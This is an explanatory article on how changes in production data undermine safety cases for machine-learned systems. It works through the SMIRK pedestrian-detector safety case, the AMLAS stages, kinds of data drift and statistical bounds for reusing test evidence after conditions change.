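# How changing production data undermines the validity of safety cases for deployed AI

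## What is a safety case, and what does it assume about data?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write safety cases for reactors, railways and aircraft, and increasingly for systems that contain a machine-learned model, such as a car that brakes by itself for pedestrians. A machine-learned model gets its behaviour from example data, and its developers then measure its safety on further examples. The resulting evidence applies to similar data. Production data, the inputs the system receives in real use, keeps changing as winter comes, people buy new kinds of scooter, or a hospital replaces its scanners. A safety case is valid only while every claim in it is supported by evidence that still applies to the system and its current conditions. Changes in production data can therefore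 invalidate a safety case even if the hardware and software stay the same.

### The parts of a safety case

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition, under which a safety case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The phrase "in a given operating environment" ties the whole argument to a set of conditions.

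A claim is a statement that must be true for the argument to hold, such as "the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000". The argument is the reasoning that breaks a large claim into smaller ones, until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to settle it. Evidence can be a test result, an inspection record or a mathematical proof. Context specifies what a claim refers to, such as the version of the system, the roads and the weather. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it.

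Safety cases are older than machine learning. British nuclear operators have long had to write them for their sites. In 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended a safety case for every offshore installation, and British regulations of 1992 made this compulsory. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also lists aerospace, rail and defence among the fields that use safety cases, and air-traffic control and medical devices among those where standards or regulations require them.

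Long safety cases are hard to follow as prose, so engineers often draw them. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses boxes and arrows, and the Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines it. In GSN, a "goal" is a claim, a "strategy" is a step of reasoning that splits a goal into sub-goals, and a "solution" is a piece of evidence. Other boxes hold context, assumptions and justifications. If conditions change and a test result no longer applies, engineers can trace the arrows back up from it to find every claim that depended on it.

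### A small safety case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle. A radar detects an object ahead and computes the time to collision. If that is under 4 seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, an outlier filter, compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it looks too different. The car brakes if the first network finds a pedestrian and the filter accepts the image.

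One branch of the argument, from the top claim down to a test result, runs like this:

- Top claim: the pedestrian recognition component meets the safety requirements that the wider system places on it, within SMIRK's operating conditions.
- Context: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.
- Assumption: the hazard analysis produced the right requirements. It identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not one.
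- Sub-claim: the component recognises pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than 4 seconds to collision.
- Narrower claim: within 50 metres, it misses the pedestrian in no more than 7% of images.
- Evidence: in an independent test on 92,592 images within that distance, it missed 2,927, or 3.2%.

The 7% limit is less alarming than it may look, because it applies to single images and the camera delivers ten a second. SMIRK also met a separate requirement for runs of five consecutive images. In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, it started braking every time and avoided a collision in 23.

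Without the outlier filter, the detector missed only 0.18% of the close images but raised false alarms in 0.21% of images within 80 metres, about twice the permitted 0.1%. The filter cut false alarms to 0.015% but raised misses to 3.2%. Both figures come from the same test images and could differ on other images.

The context in the second line of the list is a short version of the operational design domain, the conditions (places, weather, users, speeds) in which the developer declares a system fit to operate. Borg and colleagues deliberately chose a very small domain, but their safety case was still large.

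### What changes when a component is learned

For ordinary software, engineers write a specification, programmers write code to match it, and testers check the code against it. Nobody can specify this way which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. According to Paterson and colleagues, developers of learned components replace detailed specifications with representative data sets.

In supervised learning, the most common method, developers collect *n* pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where each *x* is an input such as an image and each *y* is its label. They assume that an unknown function *f* produced the labels, so that *y* = *f*(*x*), and they train a function *h* to approximate *f*. Parts of the specification are still written down, such as the 7% limit, but the labelled images now define what "pedestrian" means.

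Hawkins and colleagues point out that this vagueness appeals to developers but creates difficulties for safety. Accidents are rare, and a data set may contain few or no examples of the situations that lead to them.

A test measures how often *h*(*x*) is wrong on test data, while the safety claim is about how often it is wrong in real use. The test result supports the claim only if the two sources of inputs are alike in every respect that affects the error rate. A bigger test set gives a more precise estimate of the error rate on test data, but doesn't show that the rate in real use is the same.

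### Where data enter the argument, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from York for building such an argument, with a GSN template for each stage. It mainly covers supervised learning. SMIRK's developers followed it, and Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a detector for stop signs on British roads. All six stages involve claims about data, even those that come before anyone has collected an image.

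Stage 1 sets the scope. The claim is that the component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the environment described. For the stop-sign detector, the developers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. To turn this into a limit for each sign, they need to know how many stop signs a car passes in that distance. If, to use made-up numbers, one miss is tolerable and the car passes 100 signs, the detector may miss 1 sign in 100. On routes with 400 signs per 1,000 miles, the same detector would miss four. The requirement therefore already depends on a fact about future inputs, the number of signs the car will pass.

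At stage 2 the developers translate the requirements into terms a model can meet, and claim that the translation keeps the original intent. In the example, the detector must reach a set accuracy score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. Domain experts choose those ranges based on the conditions they expect the car to encounter, so the claim depends on how accurate their forecast is.

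The claim in Stage 3 is that the data are sufficient. AMLAS calls for three separate datasets: one to develop the model, one for the developers' own tests, and one for independent verification. The data must be relevant to the place of use, complete in the conditions they cover, accurately labelled, and balanced between classes. The worked example shows how much judgement this takes. Its images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not exist in Britain, and too few of them show heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones.

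The claim for model learning, the fourth stage, is that the chosen model meets the requirements on the developers' test data. SMIRK's developers had to choose how confident the detector must be before it reports a pedestrian, a setting that can depend on the data set used. They set the threshold at 0.448, which kept false alarms to 0.1% of the images on which they tuned it. On the next data set, with different human figures and objects, the same threshold gave a false alarm rate of 0.42% within 80 metres.

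In Stage 5, verification, people who did not build the model test the claim that it meets each requirement on data the builders have never seen. Paterson and colleagues want this data set to be deliberately difficult, with a higher share of awkward cases than occurs naturally, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. This is a good way to find faults, but the raw error rate on such a set does not predict the error rate on the road unless somebody reweights the cases by how often they occur there.

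The last stage, deployment, is the only one that deals with production data directly. Its claim is that the component keeps meeting its requirements in service. The developers record their assumptions about the inputs and build monitors to check them. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector approved for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. A measured quantity with a threshold that is tied to a claim, like the light level here, is called a safety performance indicator. The stage applies again to every update, including a retrained model.

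This is also the least developed part of the method. The 2021 guidance refers readers elsewhere for the argument and evidence about behaviour in service. Four years later, Paterson and colleagues still list as an open question how to monitor a system so that its verification evidence remains valid throughout its life.

### Four assumptions behind the 3.2%

The evidence at the bottom of the SMIRK argument is a single percentage, which supports the claims above it only if the data meet at least four conditions.

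The test images have to represent the conditions in which the system is used. SMIRK's images nearly do, because the system is used in the simulator that generated them. Borg and colleagues concede that their scenes barely vary apart from the moving clouds, and that only scripted objects appear. They also note that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in another simulator. Moving to a real road would be a much bigger change than switching simulators.

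Each kind of situation also has to occur in use as often as the testers assumed. The operational profile describes how often each kind occurs, whereas the operational design domain defines only which situations may occur. If situation *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of the inputs and the detector misses a fraction *m*ₖ of them, the overall miss rate is the sum of *p*ₖ*m*ₖ over all situations. The overall rate can therefore change when the shares change, even if the detector's miss rate in each situation stays the same.

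SMIRK's published results contain an example of this, although the paper does not highlight it. In the verification images, three human figures go through the same scripted scenes: a woman in business dress, a child and a male construction worker. The outlier filter, which was trained on three other figures, caused 13 extra misses for the woman, 203 for the child and 2,546 for the worker, all within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues give a separate miss rate at that distance only for the child, 0.81%. But since each figure accounts for about a third of the close images, the rate for the worker must be about 8%, which is over the 7% limit. The component passes, with an overall miss rate of 3.2%, because the results for the worker are pooled with those for two figures that it handles well. It would fail on a stretch of road where more than about four in five pedestrians were construction workers,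 and that road would still be within its operational design domain, which includes road workers.

The labels also have to be right. SMIRK gets its labels automatically because the simulator records exactly which pixels belong to a pedestrian. With real photographs, people draw the boxes and make mistakes, and in some fields experts disagree about the right answer. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which the same model's errors fell by 30%, in relative terms, when the labels came from three specialists who settled their disagreements rather than from a majority vote among them. Even with perfect labels, somebody has to decide what counts as a correct detection. In SMIRK's tests, the overlap between the detector's box and the true box must be at least half of their combined area.

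Finally, the sensors have to behave as they did in testing, but on a real car, lenses get scratched and garages replace cameras. SMIRK's operational design domain excludes dirt on the sensors, and its data must have the same image format and camera position as on the car. The simulated radar gives every pedestrian an identical signature, and the SMIRK paper accepts that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests.

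### Three kinds of data drift

Data drift is any change over time in the distribution of production data. There are three basic kinds, though several can happen at once and authors do not all use the same names for them. To distinguish them, let *p*(*x*) be how often each input occurs, *p*(*y*) how often each right answer occurs, and *p*(*y*|*x*) the probability that *y* is the right answer for the input *x*.

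The first is a change in the inputs, often called covariate shift, in which *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y*|*x*) stays the same. In winter, people walk along the road in long hooded coats and under umbrellas. They are still pedestrians, but a detector trained on summer pictures may miss more of them.

In the second, label shift, the frequency of outcomes (*p*(*y*)) changes, while the inputs that go with each outcome look the same as before. Suppose a bus stop opens on a quiet country road, and the share of radar alarms caused by a pedestrian rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The pedestrians look no different, and the detector still misses 3.2% of them, but the number it misses per 10,000 alarms rises from about 3 to 32.

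The third is concept drift, in which *p*(*y*|*x*) itself changes, so the same input has a different right answer. In September 2023, Wales cut the default speed limit on restricted roads, mostly lit streets in built-up areas, from 30 to 20 mph. For a model that infers the speed limit from a camera image, the right answer for a photograph of such a street with no speed sign in view changed from 30 to 20. A model trained on the old labels will still output 30, and if its developers rerun the old test, it will score as well as before.

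## Why is changing data harder to control than changing hardware or software?

A change to hardware or software usually starts with a decision. Suppose SMIRK's developers want to lower the confidence threshold of their pedestrian detector from 0.448 to 0.4. An engineer proposes the change and explains the reason, a colleague reviews it, and the new version gets a number. The safety case specifies the version it covers, so the safety team can find the claims that depend on the old threshold and rerun the tests behind them. All of this happens before release. If the new version performs badly, the developers can go back to the old one.

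Suppose instead that roadworks start where SMIRK drives. Construction workers, whom it handles worst, then make up enough of the pedestrians to push the overall miss rate past the 7% limit. Nobody at the developer decided on this change, reviewed it or gave it a number.

A change in production data is also hard to describe. An engineer can list the lines of code that differ between two versions of a program, but has to estimate from samples how production data has changed. A sample of a few dozen pedestrians is enough to show that most pedestrians are now construction workers. But if a situation that used to arise once in 100,000 inputs now arises once in 10,000, it takes tens of thousands of inputs to notice.

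The problem is well known in medicine. The NHS warns hospitals in *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)* that changes in the external environment can move a product's performance outside the safety criteria its makers validated.

### Where the changes come from

Seasonal changes are the easiest to handle because they recur at known times. A developer who collects test data from April to September has none from winter, but can wait and collect some. Changes in the population are slower. As a town's population ages, more of the people crossing its roads walk slowly or push a walking frame, but little changes from one month to the next. How fast data change also depends on what they describe. Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, a guide to running machine-learning projects in industry, contrast stock-market data, which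 are very volatile, with the appearance of elephants, which will hardly change over the next few years.

Data usually changes suddenly when a system is used in a new place or with new users. For example, a carmaker starts selling in Norway, or a hospital starts using a model on children after its makers tested it on adults. Someone decides to do this, but it may be a sales manager or a doctor who has never seen the safety case. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) lists use in a wider domain than the developers intended as one reason why inputs in service differ from those in testing.

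Sensors can change gradually or suddenly. An ageing camera gets noisier over months, while a replacement camera changes the images in an afternoon. The objects they record also age. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025), a professional network for safety engineers, describes car-park cameras that could not read some number plates because of slight flaws in the plates' coating that people easily ignore.

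Many models also read records from a database or another system whose owners can change the records overnight. Studer and colleagues give the example of an update that changes the units of a signal. If a speed of 50 km/h starts to arrive as 31 mph and no one announces the change, the model will treat it as 31 km/h, which is still a plausible speed.

Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and protects web traffic for other sites, described a similar failure. One of its models scores each web request to show whether it comes from a bot, using traits listed in a file. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the access permissions of a database to make its queries more secure and reliable. The change caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate rows, which doubled the file's size. Cloudflare's newer traffic software crashed, so the failure there was obvious. The older software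 produced no errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. Cloudflare took about three hours to find the cause and restore an earlier version of the file.

People who change a record often do not know that a model depends on it, so they cannot warn the model's safety team. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (Shivashankar, Al Hajj and Martini, 2025), a review of 124 papers, lists "undeclared consumers", systems that use data or a model's outputs without the owner's knowledge, among the causes of high maintenance costs.

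People also adapt to the system itself. Ashmore and colleagues call changes in behaviour "especially pernicious" when people are reacting to the model. Pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always brake may step out in front of them more often, so a good detector could face more dangerous situations than it did in testing. Behaviour usually changes gradually, though a trick can spread within days once someone posts it online.

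Attackers adapt on purpose, often suddenly, and they look for a model's weak spots, which ordinary drift reaches only by chance. If somebody works out which images a model misses, they can submit more of them, and the miss rate can rise well above the average of 3.2%. Cloudflare rebuilds its file every five minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly, and no human reviewer could keep up with that many rebuilds.

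### Feedback from the system's own outputs

A model's outputs can also change its future inputs through feedback loops, which Shivashankar and colleagues divide into direct and hidden. In a direct loop, the model influences the data that its developers use for retraining. Suppose a hospital model chooses which patients get a scan, and only a scan can confirm the disease. Of 100 patients who have the disease, the model sends 80 for a scan. The other 20 go home, and the hospital records them as healthy. According to those records, the model found all 80 cases. If the developers retrain on the records, the next model learns that patients like those 20 are healthy and may miss more of them.

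In a hidden loop, one system affects another's input data through the outside world. For example, a navigation app might send drivers down a quiet residential street to avoid a traffic jam. The emergency braking systems in those cars then encounter children playing much more often than on the main road. Nobody has changed the braking systems, but their operational profile now depends partly on another company's software.

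Feedback usually builds up gradually with each retraining, but it can build up faster in models that learn during use. Studer and colleagues warn that a self-reinforcing loop can make a system unstable, and they advise developers to limit the model's actions as well as monitor them.

### Practical drift and operating-environment drift

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of drift away from a safety case. In practical drift, the change happens inside the system boundary, as operators gradually relax safeguards to get better performance and the risk moves away from the level that was originally acceptable. In operating-environment drift, the world outside the boundary changes.

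Denney and Pai give the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensor data, and a controller keeps it close to the runway centreline to stop it running off the side. If the aircraft strays too far, a safeguard disengages the network. On a large, dry runway in clear weather, operators may want each aircraft to clear the runway sooner, so they let it stray further before the safeguard acts. This breaks a requirement that the safety case states as a claim. But no accident follows and traffic moves faster, so they relax another safeguard. Denney and Pai compare this to driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic when everyone is over the limit, which is not always unsafe but is riskier in general. They stress that the operators are making a trade-off and are not trying to undermine safety.

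The safety case also assumes a 5% probability that the runway markings are obscured. Operating-environment drift could raise the true probability to 10% without any change to the aircraft or its safeguards, for example if the climate gets wetter or the airport repaints the markings less often.

A relaxed safeguard and a change in the weather need different remedies. Operators can quickly tighten the safeguard again, or show that the relaxed version is safe enough. They can't reverse a change in the weather, so they have to add safeguards, get the network retrained or stop using it in the rain. The two kinds of drift can also overlap. If a decision about runway traffic lets an aircraft stray further from the centreline, the aircraft takes more of its pictures from off to one side, which changes the network's inputs. Denney and Pai propose tracking both kinds of drift with measurements tied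 to the safety case.

### Exceptions on both sides

Hardware also changes without anyone deciding to change it, because it wears. Studer and colleagues give three causes for the decay of deployed models: a changing data distribution, ageing hardware and updates to the surrounding system. The last two can occur without any change in the outside world, and both reach the model as altered inputs. They did not design their process for safety-critical systems, but a camera ages in a car just as it does in a factory. Wear is fairly predictable, however, and a garage can inspect a lens once a year.

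Software no longer changes slowly. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a document-based certification process that takes years is "untenable" for teams that deploy new models weekly or even daily. It proposes attaching machine-readable safety claims to every model and data set, and having a program block any release that breaks the safety policy. This could make fast releases manageable, but it works only when there is a release to block. Production data can change without one, as when the first snow falls, and nobody can delay that change until the tests are finished.

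Some data are well controlled. Maps, drug-dose tables and lists of speed limits can have editions, owners and release dates. Studer and colleagues recommend version control for the data that developers collect, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club wants formal change control for machine-learning datasets. But version control applies only to the file, and what the file describes can still change. If the council moves a junction, the map becomes wrong even though its file has not changed.

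Even a documented change to data can be hard to contain. Programmers limit the effects of a change by dividing software into modules, but a learned model combines all its inputs, so changing one can alter its behaviour in cases that seem unrelated. Shivashankar and colleagues cite the slogan "Changing Anything Changes Everything" to describe this problem.

### Managing data as a separate item

Since 2014, a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club has published guidance on managing data "as distinct from software and hardware". The 2025 edition concedes that the boundary is blurred. A file that tells a 3D printer how to make an aircraft part is data, but it works much like a program. The Club's reasons for treating data separately are practical:

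- People easily reuse data in a new context, but the argument that the data were fit for the old context is harder to transfer than it looks.
- When several systems share data, it may be unclear who is responsible for them.
- Data can expire, either on a fixed date or by gradually becoming less useful.
- Data are easy to change, which tempts people to make changes without control or testing.

The newest edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) lists 24 properties of data whose loss can create a hazard. Several directly concern drift: timeliness (the data are as up to date as required), lifetime (when they expire), history (an audit trail of changes) and fidelity (how well they match the real thing). This edition also adds a principle that organisations must maintain their data safety assurance "through all changes, reuse, re-deployment and re-purposing",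 with a process to detect and review changes. To claim conformance, an organisation must monitor the system's behaviour throughout its life, watch for changes in how people use it and, where necessary, analyse how those changes affect the assurance.

This goes further than ordinary change control because it covers changes that nobody in the organisation made. It is still quite general, since for each of these duties the binding requirements, in the first volume, specify only that the organisation's data safety management plan continues to apply through the life of the system. The guidance also supplements existing standards, which normally take precedence over it.

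Owners, audit trails and expiry dates help an organisation control the data it stores, but they help much less with images that a car's camera has yet to take. The 2025 edition acknowledges that real-world data for a system such as a self-driving car may be "effectively infinite", and recommends a process for extending the system whenever it encounters a situation its developers did not know about.

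### How far the contrast holds

Whether a change is controlled depends on whether somebody decides on it, whether the safety team hears about it in time, and whether anyone can reverse it. The distinction between controlled and uncontrolled change therefore only partly matches the one between hardware or software and data.

| Change | Does somebody decide on it? | Does the safety team hear beforehand? | Can anyone reverse it? |
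|---|---|---|---|
| New software version | Yes | Yes, under normal change control | Yes |
| New edition of a map | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Another team alters a database | Yes | Often not | Yes, once somebody finds it |
| Operators relax a safeguard | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| A sensor wears out | No | No, but inspections help | Yes, with a new part |
| Winter arrives | No | Yes | No |
| People adapt to the system | No | No | No |

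Ordinary change control would work for the changes in the first four rows if people applied it. The altered database and the relaxed safeguard are missed because nobody thinks of them as changes to the model or its safety case, and an organisation can correct that. The contrast with hardware and software holds fully only for changes in the outside world, which no developer can approve, postpone or undo. Reverting to an earlier version, the usual remedy for a bad software release, is unlikely to help with these outside changes, because the evidence for that version also comes from the old conditions.

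## How does a change in data make a safety argument invalid?

A change in production data can invalidate a safety case by making a claim false, or by leaving the claim true but no longer supported by the evidence. For example, a safety case may include the claim that a car's detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If fog becomes more common and the detector now misses 5 in 10,000, the claim is false. If the car goes on sale in a country where nobody has tested it, the detector may work as well as ever, but the old test results do not show that it does. The safety case is invalid in both situations, but the car is less safe only if the claim is false.

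A developer may only need to run more tests when a claim is unsupported, but a false claim calls for a change to the system or its conditions of use, such as a lower speed in fog. The safety team often cannot tell whether an unsupported claim is also false until it collects new evidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Zacchi et al., 2026) proposes recalculating confidence in the argument while the system runs, partly because shifts in the data can make the original argument less relevant.

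### How a claim becomes false

The formula for SMIRK's overall miss rate works for any system and any kind of failure:

*F* = *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*m*ₙ

As before, *p*ₖ is the share of situation *k*, and *m*ₖ is the failure rate in that situation. Drift can change either factor while the model stays the same. For example, more roadworks raise the share of construction workers (*p*ₖ), and a scratched lens raises the miss rate in low sun (*m*ₖ).

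A recent experiment shows how much *m* can vary. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. They then took 10,000 images not used in training, sorted them by weather and time of day, and measured the detector's recall, which is the share of people in the images that it found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall |
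|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

The pooled figure is higher than the other three because it includes further situations in which the detector did better. It does not indicate the result in fog, which comes from only 22 people. The expected recall in fog is 0.250 rather than 5/22, or 0.227, because the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. This barely changes estimates based on thousands of cases but pulls those from small samples towards 0.5.

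Suppose such a detector operates only in these three situations, with an invented operational profile in which 90% of the people it must detect appear in clear daytime, 9% on rainy nights and 1% in fog. Its overall recall is then 0.640. If drift changes the mix to 60%, 30% and 10%, recall falls to 0.589, so the detector misses 411 people in 1,000 instead of 360, even though its recall in each situation is unchanged.

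Whether the new mix makes a claim false or only unsupported depends on the limit in the safety case. Allowing for sampling error in the three recalls, the 95% confidence interval for overall recall is about 0.626 to 0.654 under the old mix and about 0.565 to 0.614 under the new one. A claim that recall is at least 0.62 had good support and is now almost certainly false. A claim that recall is at least 0.58 also had good support. It may well still be true, since the best estimate is 0.589, but the interval now includes values below 0.58.

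The second range is wider because the new mix gives more weight to situations with few test cases. The 22 people in fog account for less than 2% of the variance under the old mix and about half of it under the new one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends reweighting test results in this way to match the expected frequency of situations, but warns that doing so also changes their statistical significance. A developer who reports only the new average would miss the added uncertainty.

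These recalls apply to single images and don't measure how safe a car is. Herd and colleagues also point out that missing a nearby pedestrian in full view matters more than missing a distant one who is mostly hidden. But the same arithmetic applies to any system whose performance varies between situations. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions were of the easier kind, about 84% of the answers would be right. With the opposite mix, about 62% would be right.

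Whether drift appears as a change in *p* or in *m* depends partly on how finely engineers divide the situations. For example, the detector may often miss people in dark clothes at night. If dark coats come into fashion and "night" is a single situation, its failure rate rises. If the engineers separate dark clothes from light ones, both failure rates stay the same and only the shares change. Finer divisions therefore make failure rates more stable, but no division of the inputs protects against concept drift, and ten yes-or-no conditions already produce 1,024 situations, most of them with little or no test data.

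### Situations that nobody tested

The formula needs a failure rate for every situation, and for some there is none. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, deal with this by assuming the worst. Their example is a stop-sign detector for public roads in Germany. The safety target is that it misses a sign without any warning with a probability of at most 0.002. If a share *u* of its inputs comes from outside the conditions it was made for, and it fails on all of these, then

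failure rate ≤ *m*(1 − *u*) + *u*

where *m* is the upper limit that the tests support for German roads. With *u* = 0.0005, the tests have to show a failure rate of about 0.0015 instead of 0.002.

Kläs and colleagues let *u* grow over time because drivers cross into France, Germany may redesign its signs, and new types of buildings and road users appear. The safety case can therefore expire. If the tests only just supported 0.0015, the argument fails as soon as *u* passes 0.0005. Once *u* passes 0.002, even a detector that never fails on German roads cannot meet the target under this calculation.

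The claim may still be true after that date. French stop signs look much like German ones, and the detector would probably recognise most of them. Assuming that it always fails avoids relying on performance that nobody has measured, but a few tests in France might show that the assumption is far too pessimistic.

Kläs and colleagues similarly account for wrong labels by adding their share of the test data to the upper limit on the estimated failure rate, because each wrong label could hide a failure. With 100,000 test images and a target failure rate of 0.002, they allow fewer than 149 misses at 99.99% confidence if all the labels are right, but fewer than 64 if 1 label in 1,000 is wrong. Concept drift has much the same effect because it makes labels wrong that used to be right. If it made 1 label in 1,000 wrong, a test with 100 misses would pass before the drift and fail after it, even with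 the same model and test images.

### How a claim loses its evidence

Developers of very safe systems often hope to see no failures in testing. If a system has a failure rate *q* and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *N* trials is (1 − *q*)ᴺ. At 95% confidence, the developer can rule out every *q* for which this probability is below 5%. About 30,000 trials without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above 1 in 10,000.

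Suppose 0.1% of those trials, or 30, took place in snow. Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9.5% in snow. This is good enough as long as snow makes up 0.1% of use, because a 9.5% failure rate in snow would then add just under 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate. But if snow grows to 1% of use, the same 9.5% would add nearly 1 in 1,000. The tests would no longer rule out an overall failure rate near 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit in the claim.

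If the system never fails in snow, the claim is true and the car is as safe as before. But 29,970 of the 30,000 trials provide no information about how the system performs in snow, unless the developer can argue that it behaves there as it does elsewhere.

More trials with the old mix would not help much, because another 30,000 with 0.1% snow would add only 30 in snow. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* explains that confidence from failure-free tests depends on selecting each test case with the same probability as in real use. If that holds, and an observer would notice every failure, the only remaining doubt is whether there were enough tests. After the mix changes, the developer also has to doubt whether the tests represent real use.

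In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) turned this reasoning into a general rule for systems that have passed all their tests. Their work concerns the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. For each class of event, they divide its share in real use by its share in the tests. The upper limit on the overall failure rate is multiplied by approximately the largest of these ratios. In the snow example, the largest ratio is 1% divided by 0.1%, or 10. In effect, only 3,000 of the 30,000 trials still count, made up of all 30 in snow and 2,970 of the others.

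Under the rule, rare situations are the most sensitive to drift. In one of the paper's examples, a system passes 3,000 tests, only 6 of which belong to the rarest of five classes. The tests support a failure rate of at most about 0.001. If this class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of events, the limit rises to 0.040. An earlier published formula gives about 0.002 for the same case, so an engineer who relied on it would have claimed a limit about twenty times lower than the tests support.

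Bishop and Povyakalo also suggest testing rare situations more often than they occur, a remedy that requires fairly little extra testing. In their example, 300 extra tests of the rarest class reduce the limit after the change from 0.040 to 0.0022. For the car, 270 extra trials in snow, less than 1% of the total, would support the claim of 1 in 10,000 until snow exceeds 1% of use. However, it is difficult to know which situations to add. Nuclear engineers work from a list of events that the shutdown system must handle, but no one has a complete list for a public road.

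These limits are deliberately pessimistic, since they allow for all the system's failures occurring in the situation with the worst evidence. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses an average instead, and recalculates the risk whenever the operational profile changes. After *t* tests without a failure in a situation, it estimates the failure rate there as 1/(*t* + 2), which assumes that every failure rate was equally likely before testing. For the car, the overall estimate is 0.65 failures in 10,000 before the increase in snow and 3.5 in 10,000 after it, so even this milder calculation no longer supports the claim of 1 in 10,000.

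### How much is old evidence worth?

Old test results may still be useful after conditions change, but engineers disagree about how useful. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2025) argues that every change to a line of code or a neural network parameter invalidates claims based on safe operating hours. Chambers also quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London. Strigini agrees that the usual assumption, that neither the system nor its use changes, is normally wrong. But he still finds calculations based on operating hours useful as a best case, because evidence too weak to support a claim under that assumption is certainly too weak when the system or its use changes.

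Evidence can also apply only to a narrow set of conditions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes an invented record of 50,000 decisions by a car's safety monitor, 4 of them wrong. All of them come from daytime city driving on dry roads, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software. The paper's statistical model assumes a stable operational profile within these conditions, meaning that how often each kind of situation occurs does not change. A decision at 15.1 metres per second falls outside these conditions, although most engineers would probably consider 50,000 decisions at slightly lower speeds relevant to it.

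Conservative Bayesian inference can give old evidence partial weight. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state exactly how likely each possible failure rate was before testing. The conservative version requires only a few beliefs that other evidence can justify, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior probabilities that fit them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended the method to a driverless car that moves to a new environment.

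Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unmodified car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. The claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. They start with 80% confidence that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. They base the second belief on the share of difficult scenarios, which falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer.

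After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from winter raises it to 89.9%, about as much as an estimated 120 more summer scenarios would. Collecting more winter scenarios hardly helps, because confidence levels off.

The exchange rate is specific to these invented inputs, and the example is favourable because conditions get easier. The same argument would not work for a car that has only driven in summer and now faces winter, because nobody could reasonably be 90% confident that winter is no worse. The belief also needs checking when conditions seem to get easier. Summer has less rain, but it may have more cyclists and children on the road, and a detector that handles them badly could do worse in good weather.

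### A limit that works for any kind of drift

All these calculations require dividing the inputs into situations. A more general result requires only the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

If each outcome has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 when the system fails and 0 when it works, the expected loss can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new data distributions. It rises by this much if the system always fails on the inputs that have become more common and never fails on those that have become rarer. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a paper on classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better result, gives the standard proof of this limit.

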